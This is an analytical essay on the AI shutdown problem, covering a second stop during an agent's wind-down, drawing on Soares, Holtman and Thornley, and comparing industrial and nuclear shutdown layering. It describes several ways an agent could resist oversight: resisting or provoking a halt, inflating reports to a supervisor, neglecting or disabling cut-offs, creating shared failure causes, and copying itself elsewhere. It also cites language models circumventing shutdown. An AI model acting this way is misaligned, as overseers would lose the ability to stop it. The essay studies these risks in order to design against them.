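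Soares and colleagues prove their theorems for one button and don't discuss a second stop. The rest of this example extends their results, using invented numbers. It replaces U_N with U_S, and shutting down with being halted. Theorem 1 then implies that the agent will, if it can, give something up to make a halt less likely whenever being halted is worth less to it than some threshold. Theorem 2 implies that it will, if it can, give something up to make a halt more likely whenever being halted is worth more to it than some other threshold.

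Suppose finishing the wind-down is worth 9, being halted is worth h, and there is a 50% chance that somebody will use the second stop. At a cost of 1, the agent can lower that chance to 10%, perhaps by assuring the crew that all is well. For the same cost, it can raise the chance to 90%, perhaps by swinging the beam about. As in the 2015 paper, the cost comes out of the score for finishing, so the agent pays it only if nobody halts it. Its expected scores are:

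- Leaving the stop alone: 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × h = 4.5 + 0.5h
- Making a halt less likely: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × h = 7.2 + 0.1h
- Making a halt more likely: 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × h = 0.8 + 0.9h

Resisting is better than leaving the stop alone if 7.2 + 0.1h is more than 4.5 + 0.5h. That means 2.7 is more than 0.4h, so h is below 6.75. Provoking a halt is better than leaving the stop alone if 0.8 + 0.9h is more than 4.5 + 0.5h, so 0.4h is more than 3.7 and h is above 9.25. Three values of h show the pattern:

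| Value of being halted | Leave the stop alone | Make a halt less likely | Make a halt more likely | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 5.3 | Resist |
| 8 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | Leave it alone |
| 10 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 9.8 | Provoke a halt |

If the agent bore the cost whether or not somebody halted it, the gap would be wider, with thresholds at 6.5 and 11.5. The agent would still resist a halt below 6.5 and provoke one above 11.5.

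### A gap that moves

A designer could try to set h somewhere between 6.75 and 9.25, but that range assumes finishing the wind-down is worth 9. If it is worth V, the thresholds are V − 2.25 and V + 0.25. Suppose h is fixed at 8. If a lorry arrives with ready-made steel braces and V rises to 11, the thresholds become 8.75 and 11.25, so h is too low and the agent resists. If the wind picks up and V falls to 6, they become 3.75 and 6.25, so h is too high and the agent tries to get itself halted. Soares and colleagues make the same point about an agent that starts out indifferent to its shutdown button and then wins the lottery.

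The gap also narrows as manipulation becomes easier for the agent. If manipulation lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, the gap runs only from 8.775 to 9.025. The designer therefore has to be most precise with the agents that are best at manipulating people.

Holtman's simulated car factory shows how hard it is to set the right reward. Holtman tried rewards from 0.5 to 3.5, in steps of 0.5, for each electric car built after the button press. The agent left the timing of the press alone only when the reward was 2. It lobbied for a later press when the reward was lower and an earlier press when it was higher.

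On the building site, the agent would probably resist being halted. Suppose U_S scores each outcome as 10 minus its expected harm in the earlier comparison of wind-downs. Bracing the wall does 1 point of harm, so it scores 9. If somebody halts the agent after it lowers the load but before it starts bracing, the harm is 5, so the score is 5, well below 6.75. The more harm the agent expects to prevent by finishing, the more reason it has to avoid being halted.

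No fixed value of h can solve this, and *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why without using numbers. The owners want the agent to put effort into turning a badly braced wall into a well-braced one, but none into swapping either wall for a halt, or the reverse. If the agent refused those swaps because it valued a halt exactly as much as each wall, it would also value the two walls equally and wouldn't bother with the better bracing. So it must have no preference between a halt and either wall, without valuing them equally. A utility function can't represent that, because it gives every outcome a number.

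An agent without a utility function might still misuse the stop. According to the post, it could arrange to be halted on days when the bracing was going badly, and block an equal number of halts on other days to finish the wall well. The overall chance of a halt would stay the same and the walls would turn out better, but the owners would no longer decide when the agent stopped. One reply under the post is that such interference uses up resources, so an agent with the right kind of incomplete preferences would still avoid it.

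The agents that Thornley (2025) proposes have incomplete preferences, because they compare only courses of events of equal length. Thorstad points out a drawback of this, using small grid worlds in which agents collect coins. Agents trained this way choose at random between a short run and a long one, even if the long run would yield far more coins. During a wind-down, such an agent might be as ready to stop after 12 minutes, leaving the wall unbraced, as after the 48 hours needed to brace it.

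### What a second order tells the agent

Thorstad objects more generally that theorems of this kind describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it for anything. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent may revise its estimates after an urgent request to stop, and if it cares about people's wishes, it also has a direct reason to comply.

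In the worked example, suppose being halted is worth 5, so the agent would normally resist. Then the crew shout that the wall is moving, and the agent lowers its estimate of V from 9 to 5. The gap now runs from 2.75 to 5.25, which includes 5, so the agent leaves the stop alone. This is a reason to expect less resistance than the theorems suggest, at least from an agent that trusts the crew's judgement. But people need the second stop most when the agent's judgement is faulty. If the agent is sure that its load calculations are right, it may conclude that the crew are mistaken, keep V at 9 and resist.

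Evidence from language models suggests that clear priorities help. Thorstad describes a test in which Schlatter and colleagues warned 13 models, partway through a list of maths problems, that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025) got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt telling them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

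None of these models was winding anything down. But a model told to stop at once during a wind-down has two orders that may seem to conflict, since it was already told to make things safe. Its operators should tell it beforehand that the order to stop at once takes priority.

### Indifference to the second stop

A designer could use utility indifference again instead of fixing h in advance. The short mathematical note *indifference utility functions* gives a version that works for a switch between any two utility functions, including a switch from U_S to a score for being halted. The correction then adjusts to the value of the wind-down. When the braces arrive and V rises from 9 to 11, the correction rises by 2, so the agent still gains nothing by preventing a halt.

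But the fault that Theorem 6 identifies in the 2015 version of indifference also returns. This claim, too, extends the published result. Suppose the second stop is a radio cut-off on the crane, and charging the cut-off's battery would take time from the bracing and lower the score for finishing from 9 to 8.9. With the correction, the agent lets the battery run down because it expects 8.9 if it charges the battery and 9 if it doesn't, no matter how likely a halt is or how badly the crane would behave without a working cut-off.

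The agent has no incentive to maintain the cut-off during normal work either, because it places no value then on preparing for a wind-down, let alone on preparing a way to interrupt one.

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a project team that leaves the risk of cancellation out of its plans. Holtman's correction is designed for repeated changes of goal, so it could cover both the start of a wind-down and its interruption. Holtman also extends the minimum standard of readiness to a list of possible later goals, with a penalty if the agent loses the ability to pursue any of them. That list could include "Halt the crane within two seconds", both while the agent is building and during the wind-down.

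Holtman also simulated what happens when people have a second way to stop the factory. If the agent keeps making petrol cars after they have changed its goal, they conclude that something is broken and disable the petrol car machinery by force. This gave the corrected agent a new reason to lobby against the change of goal, and it did so at five of the eleven levels of lobbying power tested, though not at the highest levels. The agent plans as though the change won't affect it, so it expects to keep making petrol cars after the change and to have its machinery disabled. Adding a second way to stop an agent can therefore interfere with a correction that worked for the first.

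A further danger is that an agent winding things down may also disable the switch that stops the wind-down. An indifferent agent leaves a button alone only if interfering with it would set back the agent's goal. In Holtman's earlier factory simulation, the agent ignored the button when disabling it would reduce one step's production by 1%. When disabling it made no difference to production, the agent might do so. When either disabling or pressing the button would raise production by 1%, the agent did one or the other. Hudson's method has the same limitation, and Hudson advises making sure that disrupting the channel for stop orders would set back the agent's goal at least slightly. On the building site, cutting power to the site office might be a sensible step in the wind-down and also disable the radio that carries the second stop. The cut-off should have its own power supply, which the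 agent can't switch off.

### A halt with nothing left to do

The simplest second stop cuts the power to the crane's motors and lets its brakes close. Nothing chooses actions after that, so nobody has to write a utility function to guide them. People may still have to deal with a beam hanging in the air, but no agent is left with a reason to resist.

If the second stop instead required the agent to put the beam down gently and then switch off, the agent would have another goal. It would assign one value to putting the beam down and another to being interrupted, so the calculation with 9 and h would apply again, this time to a third stop. Each further stop that gives the agent work to do repeats the problem.

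To avoid this, the halt must actually end the agent's activity. Conitzer imagines an AI whose shutdown button doesn't work. The AI might press the button repeatedly, or gather resources to make sure the press had counted.

A clean halt removes the need for a goal after it, but it doesn't settle how the agent behaves beforehand. Even with an off state that involves no work, Nayebi proves, no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 desiderata across a class of environments that includes switching off, rewiring and catastrophic actions. On the building site, the designer has to make sure of three things:

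- While the agent is building, it leaves the shutdown button alone.
- While it is building, it also leaves the second stop alone, since a halt would end that work too.
- While it is winding down, it leaves the second stop alone.

Setting the value of shutdown to balance U_N against U_S doesn't help with the third, which depends on how U_S compares with a halt. Some methods also suit one stage better than another. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* uses two planners, each with a veto. If a designer used them for the second stop, one planner's goal would be a halt. Doing nothing would fully achieve that goal, so that planner would veto lowering the beam.

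Hudson's transformation looks more promising here, because a designer could apply it to U_N and then again to U_S. The designer would still have to make sure the cut-off worked, and Hudson acknowledges that an agent can do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop.

### A short time limit and narrow powers

Perhaps a simpler design would be enough, in which the agent gets 15 minutes and control of only the crane before a timer cuts the power. The timer is itself a second stop, but it has an important advantage over one that people operate. If the agent can't reach the timer, it can't change its chance of being halted, so it has no reason to try. In the worked example, its only option would be to leave the stop alone.

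For the ordinary shutdown button, Holtman proposes that an operations centre keep sending signed messages that permit the agent to continue with its normal goal. If the messages stop, the agent treats this as a press of the button. A wind-down could work the same way, with permission that runs out after 15 minutes unless somebody renews it.

This works well for lowering the beam, which normally takes 12 minutes, because a halt does no harm once the beam is down. But the limit must not be too tight. Suppose the limit is 15 minutes, and there is a 10% chance that gusts will delay the work past it and the power will go off with the beam in the air. If a normal lowering does 5 points of harm and cutting the power does 50, as before, the expected harm is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5. The agent would then lower the beam twice as fast if that did 8 points of harm and always finished in time. A 30-minute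 limit that always left enough time for a normal lowering would bring the harm back to 5. A longer limit gives a faulty agent more time to do damage, but here the extra 15 minutes seem worth it unless we badly distrust the agent.

A time limit also does little to reduce the harm the agent can do each minute. An intruder who has taken over the agent needs only a few seconds to drop the beam. Fifteen minutes is long enough for the agent to send instructions to a contractor or start a copy of itself on another computer. Limiting what the agent can do matters more here than limiting its time. The crane could accept only commands to lower the beam slowly, and the agent could lose its network access as soon as the stop order arrived. Someone should still watch with a cut-off switch in hand, because even a slow beam can come down on a person.

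If the agent's powers are this narrow, though, ordinary software could probably lower the beam instead. The agent is useful mainly when something unplanned happens, such as a gust that pushes the beam over the street. It then has to be able to swing the crane, and perhaps to warn people or close the road. Each extra power makes the wind-down more useful in an emergency, but also lets the agent do more harm if it caused the emergency itself.

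Bracing the wall doesn't fit within these limits, because it takes 48 hours and needs steel, several machines and the agent's load calculations. A supervisor could renew the agent's permission every hour, but the agent would then have a reason to influence the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor refuses 2% of the time when the agent reports honestly. Over 48 renewals, the chance of a halt before the work is finished is 1 − 0.98^48, or about 62%. If the agent makes its reports slightly too optimistic and refusals fall to 0.2%, that chance drops to about 9%. As in the worked example, an agent that values the braced wall at 9 and a halt at 5 would have good reason to do this.

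Two days of bracing amounts to another building project. If the owners still trust the agent, they can assign the bracing as ordinary work, during which they can press the shutdown button again.

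## Whether the series of stops comes to an end

The second stop on the building site cuts the power to the crane, and it could fail too. If the relay that breaks the circuit sticks, somebody needs another way to cut the power, perhaps a breaker at the site entrance. The breaker could jam as well. This looks like the start of an endless series, and the worry behind it has the form of an argument:

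1. Any process that acts can go wrong.
2. Anything that can go wrong needs a stop.
3. A stop is itself a process that acts.

If all three statements are true, every stop needs another stop and no design is ever finished.

### Where the argument breaks down

Any process can go wrong, even a simple mechanical one, but some have many more ways to fail than others. An agent lowering a beam could put it down on a van, send orders to a contractor or start a copy of itself. A relay has roughly two ways to fail, which are staying closed when somebody needs it to open and opening when nobody wants it to.

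Neither of the relay's faults requires a stop. If the relay sticks, there is nothing to interrupt, and people need a second device that does the same job. If it opens by mistake, they need to turn the power back on. Only a process that does harm by continuing needs a stop, and that includes most wind-downs.

The series of stops would go on forever only if every stop acted the way a wind-down does, running for minutes or days and responding to what it finds. A designer can end the series with a stop that doesn't, such as cutting the power, which is complete once a switch moves.

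The argument leaves a smaller problem, which is that the last stop can fail, and so can any number of backups. The series ends when the designer decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, or that another device would add more risk than it removed.

### Stops that get simpler

Machine builders have a standard vocabulary for this. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* describes in a sentence each:

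| Category | What happens | On the building site |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | The crane loses power with the beam in the air |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | The crane lowers the beam, then loses power |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | The crane lowers the beam and stays ready to move |

According to *Stop Category*, a short guide from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, categories 0 and 1 are allowed in an emergency, but category 2 is allowed only for changing the operating mode. An emergency wind-down is therefore acceptable as long as it ends with the power off.

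If the power cut in a category 1 stop waits until the machine has stopped, a machine that never stops will never lose power. A timer avoids this, but it may cut the power too early. The second stop on the building site is a category 0 stop that backs up a category 1 stop.

Operating systems stop programs in a similar order. On many Linux computers, a program called systemd starts and stops the others. It first requests that a service end by sending it a signal called SIGTERM. The service can then wind down by saving its files and closing its connections. If anything is still running after a set delay, systemd sends SIGKILL, and the operating system ends the program without letting it respond. According to systemd's manual, developers who change this final signal should choose one that services don't usually handle themselves.

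By default, systemd ends every process that belongs to the service. Its manual recommends against ending only the main process, because the others could keep running after the service has supposedly stopped. An agent's subagents could likewise keep running after the agent stops, and systemd can end only those on its own computer.

SIGKILL may not help if the whole computer hangs while it is shutting down. In that case, systemd can use a hardware watchdog, a timer that restarts the computer unless software keeps resetting it. The default limit during a reboot is 10 minutes, and it covers only the last phase, after the services have ended. An administrator has to set a separate limit for the phase before that. The setting does nothing on a computer without watchdog hardware. By default, someone at the keyboard can also force a reboot by pressing Ctrl-Alt-Delete more than seven times in two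 seconds.

Each of these steps depends on less information than the one before. A service can detect which of its files are half-written, while systemd checks only whether processes are still running, and the watchdog checks only whether its timer has expired. This makes the later steps less vulnerable to false information, but also worse at avoiding damage.

### What the last stop costs

SIGKILL can leave a file half-written, which SIGTERM gave the program a chance to avoid. A category 0 stop carries a similar risk. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, part of the manual for a motor drive, explains that the motor coasts to a stop if no outside force is working against it. Gravity is such a force when a crane is holding a beam, so cutting the power could drop the beam unless the crane has a brake that closes when the power goes off.

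People therefore have to decide how sure they must be before they use the last stop. As before, a normal lowering does 5 points of harm and cutting the power does 50. Suppose a lowering that has gone wrong does 100 if nobody stops it. Somebody sees the beam swing and estimates a probability p that the lowering has gone wrong. Letting the agent continue has an expected harm of 5 + 95p, so cutting the power is better only if p is above 45/95, or about 47%.

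Suppose the owners fit better brakes and keep people away from the area under the hook, so that the harm from cutting the power falls to 20. The threshold then drops to 15/95, or about 16%. Making the last stop less harmful lets people use it much sooner, while they are still unsure what is happening.

Some wind-downs need protection from people who might end them too soon. CNSC, Canada's nuclear regulator, requires emergency cooling systems to be designed so that an operator can't readily stop them from sending water into a reactor after an accident. A designer could require several separate actions, or actions by different people, to block the water. The rule for shutting down the chain reaction is stricter. Once an automatic shutdown has started, an operator must have no way to stop it. The difference seems sensible because operators may occasionally be right to block the cooling, if they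 can see that the core already has enough water, but they have much less reason to keep a reactor running after its safety system has acted.

The last stop can also operate when it isn't needed. Red Hat's *Systemd shutdown fails to set the Intel TCO watchdog timeout* describes a fault in version 9.8 of the company's Linux system involving the watchdog, a device meant to end shutdowns that hang. During a normal shutdown, systemd failed to give the watchdog its usual 10 minutes, then failed to turn it off. About 30 seconds later, the watchdog crashed the system.

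### A second stop that works differently

A nuclear reactor may have to shut down within seconds, so a simple but slow backup is not much use. Engineers have instead made the backup different from the first stop. *The Origins & Evolution of the Second Shutdown System* (Brooks, 2001) explains how this happened in CANDU reactors, a Canadian type that uses heavy water to sustain the chain reaction. Brooks had been chief engineer at AECL, which developed them.

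The first CANDU reactors shut down by draining the heavy water from the core. *Safety Systems*, a chapter on reactor design, describes this method as highly reliable but rather slow, especially in larger cores. It also removes water that could be useful in an emergency. At a larger plant, Pickering-A, the designers added rods that dropped into the core. But the same electronics triggered the rods and the draining, so a single fault could have disabled both.

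The Canadian regulator at the time required the designers to analyse accidents in which the shutdown system didn't work at all. They calculated that the power surge would break the core apart and end the chain reaction, apparently without seriously threatening the containment building. In a sense, the last stop in this series was the reactor's destruction. Brooks calls the designers' analysis "somewhat speculative" because there were few relevant experiments.

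At the next plant, Bruce-A, equipment just above the core formed part of the containment, so the designers wanted to make this outcome much less likely. They proposed a second, independent shutdown system that would respond only to signs of excess power. The regulator insisted that any second system cover every kind of accident the first did. In return, the regulator let the designers assume that one of the two would always work, as long as they assumed it was the less effective one. Brooks believes the regulator saw this as a reasonable exchange for not asking them to analyse the core breaking apart. The series ended at two systems because the regulator agreed not to ask what would happen if both failed.

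The designers tried to remove anything that might disable both systems. The rods dropped in vertically, so the second system's tubes ran horizontally. Compressed helium forces a neutron-absorbing liquid through these tubes and into the heavy water. The designers chose a liquid over horizontal rods because an accident that damaged one set of rods could damage the other. *CANDU Safety* (2001) describes microprocessors in later plants that different groups programmed in different languages, so that the two systems had separately written software. The NRC (1994), the US nuclear regulator, describes a further precaution in the CANDU 3 design, where the rods act first and the liquid follows only if the power keeps rising to a second, higher level.

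Fixing one problem in a stop can create another. The helium would have followed the liquid into the reactor, so the designers put a floating ball in each tank to seal the outlet once the liquid had gone. But a ball that lost its buoyancy would prevent the tank from working the next time. The designers therefore made the balls from solid polyethylene, which floats, and checked that they were tough enough by dropping one from the top of a tower onto concrete.

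The designers also had to keep the liquid from seeping into the reactor during normal operation. Valves would have done this, but they would have had to open reliably in an emergency, and testing them with the reactor running would have required several in each pipe. The designers left them out, and operators instead drain some of the liquid from time to time. This made the stop simpler but added upkeep.

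CNSC now requires two separate, independent and diverse means of shutdown. They must use stored energy, such as a raised weight or compressed gas, so that shutdown doesn't depend on a power supply. The target is less than one failure in 100,000 demands. CNSC recognises that the two may not be completely independent, partly because both act inside the same core. A burst pipe there could damage the guides for the rods and perhaps also the nozzles for the liquid.

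Even a slight dependence between the two systems can make them much more likely to fail together. Suppose each system fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail about once in a million demands. But if just 1% of each system's failures came from a cause that disabled both, they would fail together about 11 times in a million, which is above the limit.

### How many layers are worth having

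The same calculation applies to layers of stops on an agent. Suppose each stop fails one time in ten, and a tenth of these failures come from a cause that disables every stop at once. Engineers call this the beta factor model, and a handbook from the NRC suggests it for cases where information about shared causes is limited. The probability that all n layers fail is:

P(n) = βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

Here q is the chance that a single stop fails, and β is the fraction of its failures that have a shared cause. With both at 0.1, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09^n. The probability that all the layers fail is 0.0181 with two layers, 0.0107 with three and 0.0101 with four. If the layers were independent, the figures would be 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001.

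Adding layers cannot bring the risk below 0.01, because the shared causes disable every layer, however many there are. Reducing the shared causes is more useful. Halving β to 0.05 while keeping three layers lowers the risk to 0.0059, a much bigger improvement than a fourth layer would make.

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, similarly tells inspectors in *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023) that adding duplicate parts can raise the reliability a designer may claim only up to a limit. For a single system, that limit is typically between one failure in 1,000 demands and one in 100,000, depending on the case, however many duplicates the system contains. ONR also warns that extra parts can do harm. For example, each additional pressure-relief valve is one more valve that might open when it shouldn't.

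To include that kind of harm, suppose each layer has a 2% chance of wrongly cutting off a wind-down that people need. An interrupted wind-down does 20 points of harm, and a faulty one that nobody can stop does 100. The table adds up the expected harm from one faulty wind-down and one good one:

| Layers | Chance that all fail | Harm from failed stops | Chance of a wrong cut-off | Harm from wrong cut-offs | Total |
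|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 10.00 | 0.0200 | 0.40 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 0.0181 | 1.81 | 0.0396 | 0.79 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 0.0107 | 1.07 | 0.0588 | 1.18 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.0101 | 1.01 | 0.0776 | 1.55 | 2.56 |

Three layers are best, because the fourth prevents 0.07 points of harm and causes about 0.38. The totals leave out the 20 points of harm that even a justified cut-off causes, but three layers would still be best if that harm were included.

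The best number of layers depends on how often wind-downs go wrong. If nine in ten go well, the expected harm over ten wind-downs is 13.6 with one layer, 8.9 with two and 11.7 with three, so two layers are best. The exact number matters less than the general pattern. The first backup prevents a great deal of harm, but later ones soon add more harm than they prevent.

The model is crude because it assumes that every layer is equally reliable and that a cause disables either one layer or all of them. The NRC's risk models also allow for causes that disable only some of the layers. β is also hard to measure. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) describes shared failures in nuclear safety systems as rare, and with so few cases, a designer could easily be wrong about β by a factor of several.

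Different equipment can still use the same kind of part. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps both failed because of their packing, the material that seals the pump. The NRC recommends leaving such links out of its models because the data are too limited, and acknowledges that this may underestimate the risk.

### The agent as a shared cause

In all these examples, the shared cause is something without intent, such as a fire, a design error or a worn seal. A capable agent with a reason to finish its wind-down might deliberately disable one stop after another, and it could choose a moment when one layer was already out of service for repair.

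ONR lists four main ways in which separate systems can depend on each other: shared services such as electricity, a shared location, a shared operating principle, or the same human error. The agent on the building site could create all four kinds of dependency between the layers. It might route two cut-offs through one cable, put both in the same cabinet, order the same model of relay for each, and write the maintenance instructions for everyone who tests them. Each of these decisions could also save money, so the agent might make them without intending to defeat the stops.

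The layers may also rely on the agent for information. Suppose one cut-off operates when the beam reaches the ground, a supervisor watches the beam's height on a screen, and another program checks that the height is changing as planned. If all three get the height from the agent, they are really one layer, because a mistake or a lie by the agent would give all three the wrong height.

Routine tests may miss all of this and give too low a value for β. A technician who tests each cut-off on an ordinary day, with a cooperative agent, learns how often it fails by accident but little about what would happen if the agent were trying to keep the crane running.

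Suppose half of all failures had a shared cause instead of a tenth. Two layers would then fail with probability 0.0525 and three with 0.0501. In the table's calculation, two layers would be best, with an expected harm of 6.04, more than double the previous best of 2.25. If every failure had a shared cause, extra layers would only add wrong cut-offs, and one layer would be best, with an expected harm of 10.4.

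Nuclear engineers already worry about this kind of link in software. The IAEA's *Criteria for diverse actuation systems for nuclear power plants* (2018) singles out programmable digital protection systems as a source of shared failures and describes using a different system as a backup. The CANDU approach of having separate groups write the software helps because the groups are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. This approach would help much less if both groups had copies of the same AI model write their code, even in different languages. At least one of the layers that can stop an agent should be designed, maintained and monitored without any involvement from the model that runs the agent.

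### The case for a final physical cut-off

A physical cut-off can meet that condition. On the crane, it could be a switch in a locked box, on its own cable, that cuts power to the motors and lets a spring close the brakes. The switch works without any judgment about whether the agent is right, and engineers can inspect every part and test it without asking the agent anything. If the brakes need power to stay open, cutting the cable also stops the crane, so an agent that tried to disable the switch that way would only stop itself.

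It also covers mistakes in the agent's goals. Holtman proves that a corrected agent will accept changes to its goals, but only in worlds that meet certain conditions. In one world that doesn't meet them, an unstoppable weasel gets into the agent's computer and scrambles the agent's goals by chewing through the wiring. This would undo any correction to the goals, but a brake on the crane would still work. Holtman recommends several layers of safety for any advanced agent.

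The most serious objection is that a cut-off works only where the equipment can safely be off, and the cooling pumps at Fukushima had to keep running. If an agent ran pumps like those, it would be better to cut its connection to them and let simpler equipment or people keep them running. That is also a physical cut-off, but whatever keeps the pumps running can fail and needs its own backups.

A switch also stops only the equipment connected to it. Holtman thinks a physical off switch is often an easy solution for a limited agent, such as a self-driving car, as long as nothing the agent controls can damage the switch or keep people from using it. The problem becomes hard when an agent can create or take control of new equipment without limit, as Holtman thinks any sufficiently advanced agent with an internet connection can. Such an agent could have a copy of itself running elsewhere before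 anyone reached the switch.

Somebody also has to decide to use the switch. An agent that can't touch it may still persuade the person who holds the key that everything is fine. An automatic trigger avoids this, but it brings back the risk of wrong cut-offs, and an attacker who learned how to set it off could stop the crane at a dangerous moment.

For a machine in one place, the case for a physical cut-off seems much stronger than the case against. The crane's owners should install one, keep it out of the agent's reach, and fit brakes good enough that nobody is afraid to use the cut-off. An agent that works through rented computers and online accounts may have no single physical cut-off. The nearest equivalent is for several companies to block its access at the same time, and they may have to keep the agent from finding out in advance.
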